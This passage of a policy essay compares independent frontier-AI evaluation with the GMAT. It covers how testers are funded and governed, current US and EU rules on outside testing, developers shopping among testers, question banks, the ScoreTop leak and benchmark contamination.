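That isn't enough if the payers control the total budget. Suppose the law lets the developers set the budget each year, with votes in proportion to payments, and A and B have 70% of the votes. After an embarrassing report, they could halve the budget to $25 million without breaking the law or withholding a payment. A would save $10 million, which is trivial for a company of its size, but the testing body would lose half its income.

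So somebody other than the payers has to set the sum, preferably several years ahead. They could fix either the rate or the total. At a fixed rate of 0.05%, the body's income would rise and fall with the industry's sales. If a harsh report cost A a tenth of its revenue, and no rival picked up the customers, the body would lose $2 million, or 4% of its budget. If the law fixed the total at $50 million, the other four developers would together pay $1.25 million more and the body would lose nothing. A fixed total fits payer separation better, though a legislature or regulator would have to raise it as testing became more expensive, and developers could lobby against the increase.

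A developer might also refuse to pay and go to court. If A withheld its share during two years of litigation, the body would be short by $40 million, which a reserve of about one year's budget would cover. Ideally, the levy would begin about a year before testing to build that reserve.

A testing body can be independent of the developers who fund it if they can neither withhold the money nor set the amount. This arrangement requires a law, so it is slower to set up than a voluntary fund.

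### Government budgets

The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a taxpayer-funded tester. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes it as "government-funded". No developer can cut its budget, and it can run tests that no customer is paying for. It also supports other evaluators, such as METR, which lists it as a funder.

Ministers can, however, cut the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute or change its priorities. In February 2025 the British government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and gave it a sharper focus on security. A government that wants AI companies to invest in the country, or that uses their models, isn't a neutral payer either.

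The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors with government oversight, partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions will erode the ability of independent US federal agencies to act as neutral technical overseers. However, the clearinghouse it proposes to assign the audits would be a federal body, so its staff could still face political pressure. A multi-year budget would protect a government tester from sudden cuts, but probably not from a new minister with different priorities.

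### Philanthropy

METR relies mainly on gifts and lists foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds among its donors. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Its rules on donations have become stricter. In an earlier fundraising post, Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote that it was open to gifts from AI companies' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made or directed by a frontier developer's employees.

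METR has many donors, none of them AI developers, so a harsh report would put little of its funding at risk. Philanthropic funding also doesn't require a law or an agreement among competitors, which is probably why so much current testing depends on it.

Philanthropy may not provide enough money, though. Barnes said that METR competes for staff with the companies it assesses, where pay was rising quickly, and that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic support too unpredictable and small for a larger testing system.

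Barnes listed the free model usage that METR gets from developers among METR's conflicting incentives, though it doesn't appear as a donation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices.

If an evaluator spent $8 million in cash and received $2 million worth of free model usage, a fifth of its resources would come from developers, even if its accounts showed no income from them. A testing body could publish the retail value of whatever it receives free, or buy its model usage out of the levy. It would still need developers' permission to use unreleased models, but paying would at least make the subsidy visible.

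Donors can also have interests in the results. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections among the Forum's twelve member organisations, the charities that fund them and AI companies. Some billionaires both invest in AI companies and fund the charities, and staff move among all three kinds of organisation. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if the companies were BP and Shell. It's a fair question about trust, though the connections don't show that any evaluator has changed a finding.

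Social ties are harder to deal with than donor funding. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for accountants. As with the Regents markers, changing who pays would not remove this kind of sympathy. Recruiting from outside the small community of AI safety researchers would help, but most people with the right skills belong to it.

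### Payment by buyers or insurers

Insurers have an unusually good reason to want an accurate test, because they lose money when a dangerous product gets a good mark. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Car manufacturers do not fund the institute, whose results affect their sales.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge lower premiums to AI developers that undergo credible assessments, but they acknowledge that this would be difficult. Car insurers can use their own claims to learn which cars are safe, because accidents are frequent and mostly independent of one another. But an AI failure could affect many customers at once, and the worst failures have no claims history. Insurers would also need clear laws on who pays for the harm.

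AI has far more buyers than developers, so a testing body funded by buyers could come closer to GMAC's model of many small payers. But published results are useful even to buyers who did not pay for them. GMAC avoids this problem because an applicant cannot use somebody else's score. A testing body could sell its results only to subscribers, but then the public would not see them. The results might also lean towards what the buyers want, as with investor-paid bond ratings. Buyers' subscriptions are probably more useful as a supplement to a levy than as a replacement.

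### Who should sit on the board

GMAC's member schools both rely on applicants' scores and are ranked partly on their average scores. In AI, mostly different organisations fill these two roles, so there are two ways to copy GMAC. An association of developers would copy its form, while a council of buyers would put the people harmed by inaccurate scores in charge, which is probably the more important feature to keep. A hospital that relies on an inflated test result has to deal with the model's mistakes after the developer has made the sale.

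Developers already have an association, the Frontier Model Forum. Its report on third-party assessments describes developers bringing in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is a sensible way for a company to find faults in its own product, but it gives the company too much control over a score that outsiders rely on, because the company decides when a test would be meaningful.

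There is still a serious case for involving developers, because a testing body that shut them out completely would make avoidable mistakes. The US telecommunications agency NTIA examined AI accountability in 2024 and judged internal evaluations "more mature and robust" than independent ones. Outside evaluators have done a great deal since then, so that comparison may be out of date, but some of the reasons for it remain. The Frontier Model Forum points out that internal teams know their systems in detail, and that few people combine expertise in AI with expertise in biology or cybersecurity. To repeat a developer's test, an assessor may also need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model.

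Industry has also started a successful inspection system. Koivula and Tlaie recount that a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect everything from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie treat this as a model for AI. But the founders were owners and operators of boilers, not manufacturers, so they would suffer the consequences of an explosion, and they shared its cost through the insurance. That makes the first TÜV a better precedent for a council of buyers and insurers than for an association of developers.

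A council of buyers would not be simple to assemble, because some of the largest buyers also make AI. MLCommons (2026), an industry association, announced an assurance programme for AI reliability backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Google trains frontier models, and Microsoft sells AI and owns part of OpenAI. The council would need a rule excluding any company that trains frontier models or has a large stake in one that does, and would therefore lose some of its most knowledgeable members.

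Buyers also don't represent everyone whom a model can harm. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the victims may never have bought anything from the developer. AI hiring tools are a more ordinary example, since employers buy them but job applicants suffer if they are biased. A 2021 New York City law required audits of these tools, but it appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center for Democracy and Technology discusses the law in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) and warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A board of only buyers could neglect those harms even without pressure from developers.

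A reasonable board of fifteen might therefore have six buyers, three insurers and six public representatives, such as independent scientists and people from consumer or labour organisations. No group would have the majority that schools have at GMAC. Developers would sit on a technical committee, where they could explain why a test was faulty and comment on proposed changes, but they would not vote on the budget, the choice of tests or the results.

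Buyers would also give the testing body leverage that a board of experts could not. The GMAT matters because business schools ask applicants for a score, and large buyers of AI could similarly refuse to buy any model the body had not tested. This would work only if they kept refusing as a group even when the best model on the market was untested.

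## Requiring developers to be tested and limiting their choice of tester

GMAC can't require anyone to take the GMAT. Business schools decide whether their applicants must take it, and many no longer require it.

Ethier (2025), in *Global GMAT Test Volume Fell 19% In 2025, GMAC Confirms*, reports that GMAT sittings worldwide fell by 19% in the year to June 2025, to 93,196, which cost GMAC more than $6 million in revenue. American sittings have been declining for much longer, from 117,511 in 2012 to 38,509 in the year to June 2021 and 19,620 in the year to June 2025, about a sixth of the 2012 figure.

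Ethier blames test waivers, competition from the GRE, and the disruption GMAC caused by launching a shorter exam with a new scoring scale in late 2023. The totals can't show how much each of these mattered. But in the Kelley School class described earlier, 55% of students had waivers and 17% had GRE scores, so about three times as many students skipped the exam as took the GRE instead.

Schools probably waive the exam because they compete for applicants. A school that drops the requirement can attract applicants from a rival that keeps it, even if both schools would prefer every applicant to have a score. Buyers of AI would be similarly tempted to drop a testing requirement once a competitor started saving money with an untested model.

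Swapping one exam for another is harder to spot. An applicant can try practice papers for both the GMAT and the GRE, which ETS owns, and submit a score from whichever exam suits her, even though the GRE isn't easier for everyone. The school then sees the better of two possible results. An AI developer that could choose among testers would have the same advantage and much more money to spend on comparing them.

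In theory, buyers could make testing almost compulsory without any law. Suppose five developers have models that would score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and buyers assume that an untested model is as good as the average untested model. If no models are tested, buyers assume each would score 70, so the developers of the two best models gain by having them tested. The average of the remaining three is 60, so the developer whose model would score 70 has it tested too. That leaves an average of 55, so the developer whose model would score 60 does the same. Only the worst model stays untested, and buyers correctly assume it would score 50.

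Economists call this unravelling. It fails if testing is expensive, or if buyers have other reasons to trust a model, just as schools can look at an applicant's grades and career. It also fails if a score can be missing for an innocent reason, such as a waiver. No large group of AI buyers yet refuses untested models, so most of the pressure on developers comes from governments and from their own promises.

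### Laws and promises in late 2026

Six arrangements bear on whether a frontier developer must let outsiders examine it: a European Union code of practice, laws in California, New York and Illinois, a US federal framework, and an international declaration called the Paris Call.

| Arrangement | What the developer has to do | Who picks the outsider | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Have outsiders test its most advanced models, with two exceptions | Developer | It must show compliance with EU law another way; the Commission can test the model itself and impose fines |
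| California's SB 53 | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | Developer | Nothing for using no outsiders; up to $1 million per violation for not disclosing |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | Developer | Nothing for using no outsiders; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for not disclosing |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Hire an auditor every year | Developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
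| US voluntary framework | Nothing compulsory; it may give the government early access | Government | No formal penalty |
| Paris Call | Accept outside testing "where appropriate" | Presumably the developer | No legal penalty |

Only the European arrangement requires developers to put models through outside tests routinely. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. Companies can show compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. Those that don't adhere to it must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

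That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commits a signatory to having qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to testing by its own staff. One exception is for a model that is at least as safe as an existing model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. A model that advances the frontier should not qualify, but the developer makes the comparison itself, partly by running lightweight benchmarks.

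The other exception is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few experienced evaluators, developers could use this exception quite often. The EU also hasn't settled who counts as independent. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what independence and qualifications to require of evaluators that developers hire.

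The Commission can also choose the tester itself. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it appoint experts to evaluate a model and draw them from a standing list. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert but can't pick a replacement.

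The European Commission's *Article 92* provides for fines if a developer fails to give the Commission access, and the AI Act caps these at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that its developer has broken the law. This arrangement is closer to the GMAT than anything in American law, because somebody other than the developer chooses the examiner and a developer that refuses can lose its customers. But the Commission doesn't have to evaluate every model, so its evaluations are more like spot checks than an entrance exam.

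California and New York require much less. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach the use of third parties. When they release a model, they must also report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used none could probably comply by saying so. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

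A version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), contains almost the same disclosure duties as SB 53 and sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

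Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must have relevant expertise, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

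But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It can change auditors every year, and it doesn't have to name the firms it interviewed and turned down. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether Anthropic could hire Accenture despite their other business together.

If a developer refused to hire an auditor, the state's attorney general could sue it for up to $1 million, and for up to $3 million for each later violation. The largest developer in the earlier levy example, with revenue of $40 billion, takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. An EU fine of 3% of revenue would cost it $1.2 billion. The money alone is unlikely to persuade a large developer to hire an auditor, though even a small fine might matter if openly breaking the law frightened customers.

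All three state laws also define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with fewer is exempt from the duties that apply to frontier models, however capable it is. As training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build very capable models below the threshold.

The American federal arrangement is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*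 (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. A developer thinking of refusing a test would surely remember these events, though they don't prove that the government would punish a refusal.

This gives the government leverage, but nobody else gets a score. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Buyers can't use a test without knowing what it covered and how the model did.

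The Paris Call is weaker still. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), it contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The words "where appropriate" also allow tests to be skipped whenever they are inconvenient. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

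### Auditing a company or testing a model

The Illinois audit examines a company's procedures. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each new model on whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and to delay release if the score is above 60%. An auditor would check that staff ran the test, recorded the score honestly and followed the rule. The company could pass even if the test questions were badly chosen or 60% was a reckless limit. Testing the model would show what it could do, but not whether executives had ignored staff to release it on time.

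Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from making companies document their procedures to making them show that the procedures work as intended. This is an improvement on self-reporting, but the developer still writes the framework, sets the thresholds, and can change either if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. A developer with a modest framework could therefore pass more easily than one with an ambitious one.

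In business education, AACSB accredits schools and a separate body, GMAC, tests applicants. In AI, people often use the same words for both jobs. For *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the nonprofit Fathom interviewed people who assess AI systems for a living. The paper quotes Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, who complains that "AI audit" can refer to such different activities that it's almost impossible to know what anyone means by it.

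Brundage and colleagues propose both requiring developers to be tested and limiting their choice of tester. In what they call frontier AI auditing, private auditors would use non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards. They would look for deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released.

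Brundage and colleagues also sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence a reader can have in them. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, they have more access, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at its risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

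A scale like this would help in Illinois, where audits of very different depth could satisfy the same clause. But it would not produce anything like a GMAT score, because if two developers each comply with their own frameworks, a buyer still can't tell whose model is more dangerous. Auditors could check how a developer behaves, but buyers would also need a common test of the models.

Some of the proposal's co-authors have a stake in it because they work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might get more work if auditing became normal. One co-author is from Fathom, so the agreement between Fathom and Brundage and colleagues on several points is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. But the co-authors know how much influence developers have over outside testers, and they recommend some restrictions on their own profession.

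### Choosing among testers

A developer can benefit from choosing its tester even if every tester is honest. Suppose a model ought to fail, but each tester has a 30% chance of missing the problem, independently of the others. If the developer goes to one tester, the model wrongly passes 30% of the time. If it goes to three and publishes only the best result, the model wrongly passes about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). If it had to publish all three results, and one failure were enough to fail the model, the model would wrongly pass less than 3% of the time (0.3³).

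Having several testers can therefore be either dangerous or very useful, depending on who decides which results count. The strict rule can fail safe models, since testers make mistakes about those too. If three testers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the model would have a 27% chance of at least one failure. Reviewing disputed findings would be better than treating every failure as final. Real testers also tend to share methods and make some of the same mistakes, so extra testers would help less than these figures suggest.

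**Licensing** is the remedy with the most support. Fathom found that buyers rely on reputation and personal contacts to find an evaluator. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate" and that he would build accreditation first. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that OpenAI's Lama Ahmad similarly described a lack of clear frameworks for deciding which evaluators to trust, and on what subjects.

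Brundage and colleagues want a programme that would accredit auditors at different levels and in different specialisms. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board described earlier, would oversee the programme and could revoke accreditation. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. They also want standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry.

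The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July that has not become law, would move towards licensing in stages. It would require large developers to hire a verifier every year to check compliance with their frameworks. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier without a financial stake in them. After that, they could choose only from verifiers the state had accredited, and the state could bar a verifier's employees from joining a frontier developer for a time after they left. The verifier would publish the summary of its report, whereas in Illinois the developer does this.

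Anthropic's draft federal bill, by contrast, would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The new wording could determine whether the Illinois audits continue.

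On balance, requiring testers to hold a licence seems worthwhile, provided that the licensing office doesn't answer to developers and can't take a licence away over a single unwelcome result. If the law required a test but let anyone carry it out, a developer could comply by hiring the least demanding firm. There are still reasonable arguments against licences. Few organisations can test frontier models, and a slow licensing office could keep new testers out. A government could also refuse licences to testers whose findings it disliked.

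Licensing testers would not stop developers from shopping among them. In Gujarat, official certification did not keep auditors honest. A licensing body would have to recheck testers' work as well as their qualifications, and it would need a standard to judge that work against. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she always works with the client to define what a good result is. This can suit a test of one company's product, but it gives a licensing body little basis for saying that a tester was too lenient.

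Assigning testers at random, as in the Gujarat trial, takes away the developer's choice. The Commission can already select experts from the EU's standing list without a further procedure, so that list could serve as the pool. The regulation doesn't require a random draw, however.

But the pool of eligible testers may be tiny. Suppose a list has twelve testers, of whom four understand biological weapons, and two of those four have worked for the developer in the past year. The draw is then between the other two. A developer could also shrink the pool on purpose by giving strict testers small contracts, which would disqualify them for a conflict of interest. Testers who wanted to stay eligible would have to turn down that work, so they would need another source of income, such as the levy.

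Requiring developers to disclose every tester they approach would be cheaper and would leave them free to choose their tester. A buyer who could see that a developer had hired three testers but published only one report would be suspicious about the missing reports. None of the three state laws clearly requires this disclosure. California requires developers to report the extent to which evaluators were involved, but that might not cover a tester the developer consulted and then dropped.

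Disclosure would probably work best if the tester registered each job before starting it. Fathom suggests that AI evaluation needs a registry like those used for clinical trials, so that people can compare results. Such a registry would also expose abandoned tests. It wouldn't show whether a developer had consulted testers informally before choosing one, or had privately run the testers' published tests to see which it would pass. Someone would also have to check the registry and act on what they found.

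All these rules could worsen the shortage of testers, because they add work or exclude people. Fathom argues that unclear liability already discourages evaluators from entering the field, since nobody knows who would have to pay if a system passed an evaluation and later caused harm. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, if they follow established best practice. That condition matters because an auditor who could never be liable would have less reason to be careful.

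### One common test and its rivals

One way to limit developers' choice of tester is to use a single test for everyone, as the GMAT does. If only one body can issue the required score, developers can't shop around for a tester, and buyers can compare results directly. Developers and testers also wouldn't have to negotiate a new method each time.

The serious objection to a single tester is that it has blind spots. If its test misses a way of misusing a model, it will probably miss it in every developer's model. With several testers using different methods, one of them would be more likely to catch the problem, and the others could then add it to their tests. A single tester can also become slow or complacent, and without other testers for comparison, no one could show that better work was possible.

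Competition between testers does not automatically solve this. The GRE competes with the GMAT, and may have encouraged GMAC to bring out the shorter exam. Applicants can choose between the two tests and find a shorter exam more attractive, but that doesn't make it a better measure of their ability. Competing testers will try to please whoever chooses between them. They have a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses, and more reason to be accurate if the buyer does, although payments from investors seem to bias bond ratings.

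A testing body could keep the advantages of a common test by letting rival testers add to its findings but not replace them. Every frontier model would take the same core test. A second tester, drawn by lot, would then look for dangers that the core test had missed, and the testing body would have to publish that tester's findings. In the earlier example, $5 million of the $50 million budget could pay for these second tests. The rivals would build their reputations by finding faults, and a developer couldn't use a rival's favourable report to cancel an unfavourable core result.

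Schools can accept the GRE instead of the GMAT, but GMAC has never had a rival that routinely retests applicants to find out what its exam missed.

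## Writing the questions and keeping them secret

A core test for every frontier model would be of little use if developers could prepare their models for its exact questions. GMAC has the same problem with applicants, so it relies on a large item bank, a store of secret questions from which the computer selects some for each sitting of the exam.

### How GMAC makes and uses a question

Producing a GMAT question takes about 12 months on average, according to Han's *The GMAT Exam* (2021). Experts first write the question to a specification that sets its topic, format and difficulty. Reviewers check whether it measures what GMAC intended, and then whether its language and logic are sound. An international panel looks for anything that could offend or disadvantage candidates from a particular culture. GMAC then tries the question out on test takers before using it in the real exam.

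GMAC uses candidates' answers to estimate how difficult a question is, how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones, and how long people take over it. Test designers call this step calibration. GMAC also compares candidates by gender, country, language and other characteristics. If the statistics show that a question works differently for different groups, GMAC discards it, even if the reviewers found nothing wrong with the content.

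Calibration uses item response theory, which relates a person's ability to the chance of answering a question correctly. *Ignoring Discrimination Parameter in CAT Item Selection on Student Scores* (2017) lists three usual versions, with one, two or three numbers describing each question. The three-number version allows for guessing:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

- *P* is the chance that the candidate answers correctly.
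- θ (theta) is the candidate's ability, usually on a scale where 0 is average and nearly everyone falls between −3 and 3.
- *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale.
- *a* is its discrimination, or how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes *b*.
- *c* is the chance that a very weak candidate gets it right by guessing.
- exp(*x*) means the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

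Suppose a question has *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and five options, so *c* = 0.2. A candidate with an ability of 1.5 has θ − *b* = 1, so *P* = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + 0.368), or about 78%. A candidate with an ability of −0.5 has θ − *b* = −1, so *P* = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + 2.718), or about 42%. The table compares this question with two others.

| Question | Stronger candidate (θ = 1.5) | Weaker candidate (θ = −0.5) |
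|---|---|---|
| Original (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.5) | 78% | 42% |
| Higher discrimination (*a* = 2, *b* = 0.5) | 90% | 30% |
| Much easier (*a* = 1, *b* = −3) | 99% | 94% |

An examiner would learn very little about two candidates from an easy question that both would probably get right. In an adaptive test like the GMAT, the computer avoids most such questions by updating its estimate of a candidate's ability as she answers and picking further questions to suit that estimate. GMAC can compare people who answered different questions because it has calibrated the questions and knows how hard each one was.

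In *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, Han and Huh divide the computer's choice of question into three parts: balancing topics, finding the most informative question, and limiting how often candidates see each question, known as its exposure. Without the limit, the computer would keep choosing the few questions with the highest discrimination, and candidates would soon pass them on. One simple limit is to choose at random among several suitable questions.

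GMAC can also rotate questions in and out of use. *Item Pool Construction Using Mixed Integer Quadratic Programming (MIQP)* (Han and Rudner, 2014) starts with 12,000 quantitative questions from the GMAT's bank, which gives an idea of the bank's size, and divides them into 12 pools. No question can appear in more than two pools, or more than once in any four consecutive pools. These rules are hypothetical, not GMAC's own, but they show how rotation works. If each pool were used for a month, a question would be in use for at most two months of the year, with at least three months between them. Eventually a testing body retires a question for good, and can publish it as practice material.

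### The ScoreTop leak

For five years the website ScoreTop sold access to GMAT questions, some of them still in use, for $30 a month, according to FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* (2008). HeraldNet's *Business school test maker seeks Web cheaters* reports that users posted some of the questions after taking the exam. GMAC sued for copyright infringement and won a default judgment of $2.3 million against the site's operators, according to its announcement, *Courts Give Graduate Management Admission Council Domain Name Ownership, Hard Drive*. GMAC also seized the site's domain name and a hard drive with information about its users.

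GMAC then investigated about 6,000 scores from 2004 to 2007, according to Fox News' *GMAT Scores of MBA Hopefuls Tossed After Cheating Web Site Shut Down*. It cancelled the scores of 84 people and told the schools that had received them. GMAC's *Graduate Management Admission Council Completes Investigation of GMAT Test Takers Who Used* (2008) reports that 12 of them had posted live questions, and the other 72 had written on the site that they had seen its questions in their own exam. GMAC barred the 12 from the exam for at least three years and let the 72 retake it. All 84 had left written evidence against themselves, so a subscriber who read the questions and posted nothing probably kept his score.

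It isn't clear how much the leak helped anyone. Rudner, GMAC's chief psychometrician, wrote in *GMAT Cheating* that the site had very few live questions and that most users gained little or nothing, but he had an interest in reassuring people. GMAC's own court documents quoted a user who claimed to have seen 10 to 12 of the site's questions "word by word" in the exam. FairTest, which criticises standardised testing, blamed the adaptive format because it reuses the same pool of questions for weeks.

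Suppose ScoreTop had posted 5% of the questions in use, and an exam drew 50 questions at random. A subscriber would see two or three of the posted questions on average. If he would have answered half of those correctly anyway, the leak would add about one correct answer to his score. The benefit could be larger in an adaptive exam, because the computer gives similar questions to people of similar ability, so a strong candidate could learn a lot from other strong candidates. But to benefit, a subscriber had to find the questions, remember them and happen to get them in the exam.

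### Why AI uses up questions faster

Most of these obstacles disappear when the test taker is an AI model. An evaluator who tests a model through its API sends the full text of every question to the developer's computers. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that the developer could log each question and later train on it. This would cause contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

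Exam questions can get into training data without anyone intending to cheat. An engineer might add a month of logs without knowing that they include an exam, and the questions could then help every later model trained on that data. If somebody posted the questions online, they could reach every developer's models. The evaluator can try to prevent such leaks with a contract, or with secure computing that hides the questions from the developer.

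Contamination has already affected public tests. Wohnig and colleagues report that when researchers hid one of the answer options in questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4 supplied the missing option 57% of the time. Truong and colleagues mention another check, in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming website Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

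The safest rule would be never to reuse a question after a developer's servers have received it. A bank of 1,000 questions, at 50 a sitting, would then last 20 sittings, or one year if five developers each submitted four snapshots a year. GMAC could not follow this rule, because with about 93,000 exams a year it would have to write about 4.7 million questions annually. It can reuse its questions across tens of thousands of people because one candidate's memory does not pass to the next.

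The bank may not last even 20 sittings, because the best models have similar abilities and an adaptive test would give all of them the hardest questions. If only 200 of the 1,000 questions were hard enough to be informative, those would last four sittings.

Replacing ordinary questions is affordable, however. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a reasoning test made by Meta, whose 820 problems each took about 11 person-hours to write and check. At that rate, 50 new questions for each sitting would take 550 hours. At $150 an hour, 20 sittings would cost about $1.7 million, or 3% of the $50 million budget in the earlier levy example. Long tasks would be much more expensive. If a realistic software project took 200 hours to design and check, 50 of them would cost $1.5 million for every sitting.

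Fifty questions are also too few for a precise score. If a model got 60% of them right, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 3 points for 1,000 questions. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drew 1,000 unseen questions for each test from a private bank of 220,000, enough for 220 sittings without reuse. But the bank started with about 78,000 questions from Chinese university exams, and the rest were produced largely by having an AI model rewrite them, for example by turning a multiple-choice question into several fill-in-the-blank ones. A model trained on an original question might have an advantage on its variants, so the bank may effectively be much smaller.

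Calibrating questions is also difficult, because trying one out on a frontier model means sending it to the developer. A testing body could instead use open-weight models, which it can download and run on its own computers. But the best of these are some months behind the frontier, and if none of them can solve a question, the testing body can't tell whether the question is hard or impossible.

There are also far fewer models than GMAT candidates to calibrate with, though this may be less serious than it sounds. Patel and colleagues calibrated their test on 53 combinations, most of them a model paired with a setting for how long it could reason. They reported 47 of these. When they left out any one of the 47 and estimated its ability from the others' data, the estimate changed by at most 0.063, on a scale where the combinations spanned about 3.

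### SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects, became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI published it in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark adds that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Keeping the tasks secret would have prevented the contamination, but the tests would still have marked correct solutions as wrong.

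OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that frontier models went from passing 23.3% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks to passing 80.3% in eight months. AI coding improved very quickly in this period, so the rise alone is not evidence of contamination. But when the tasks are public, it is hard to tell how much of a rise comes from better programming.

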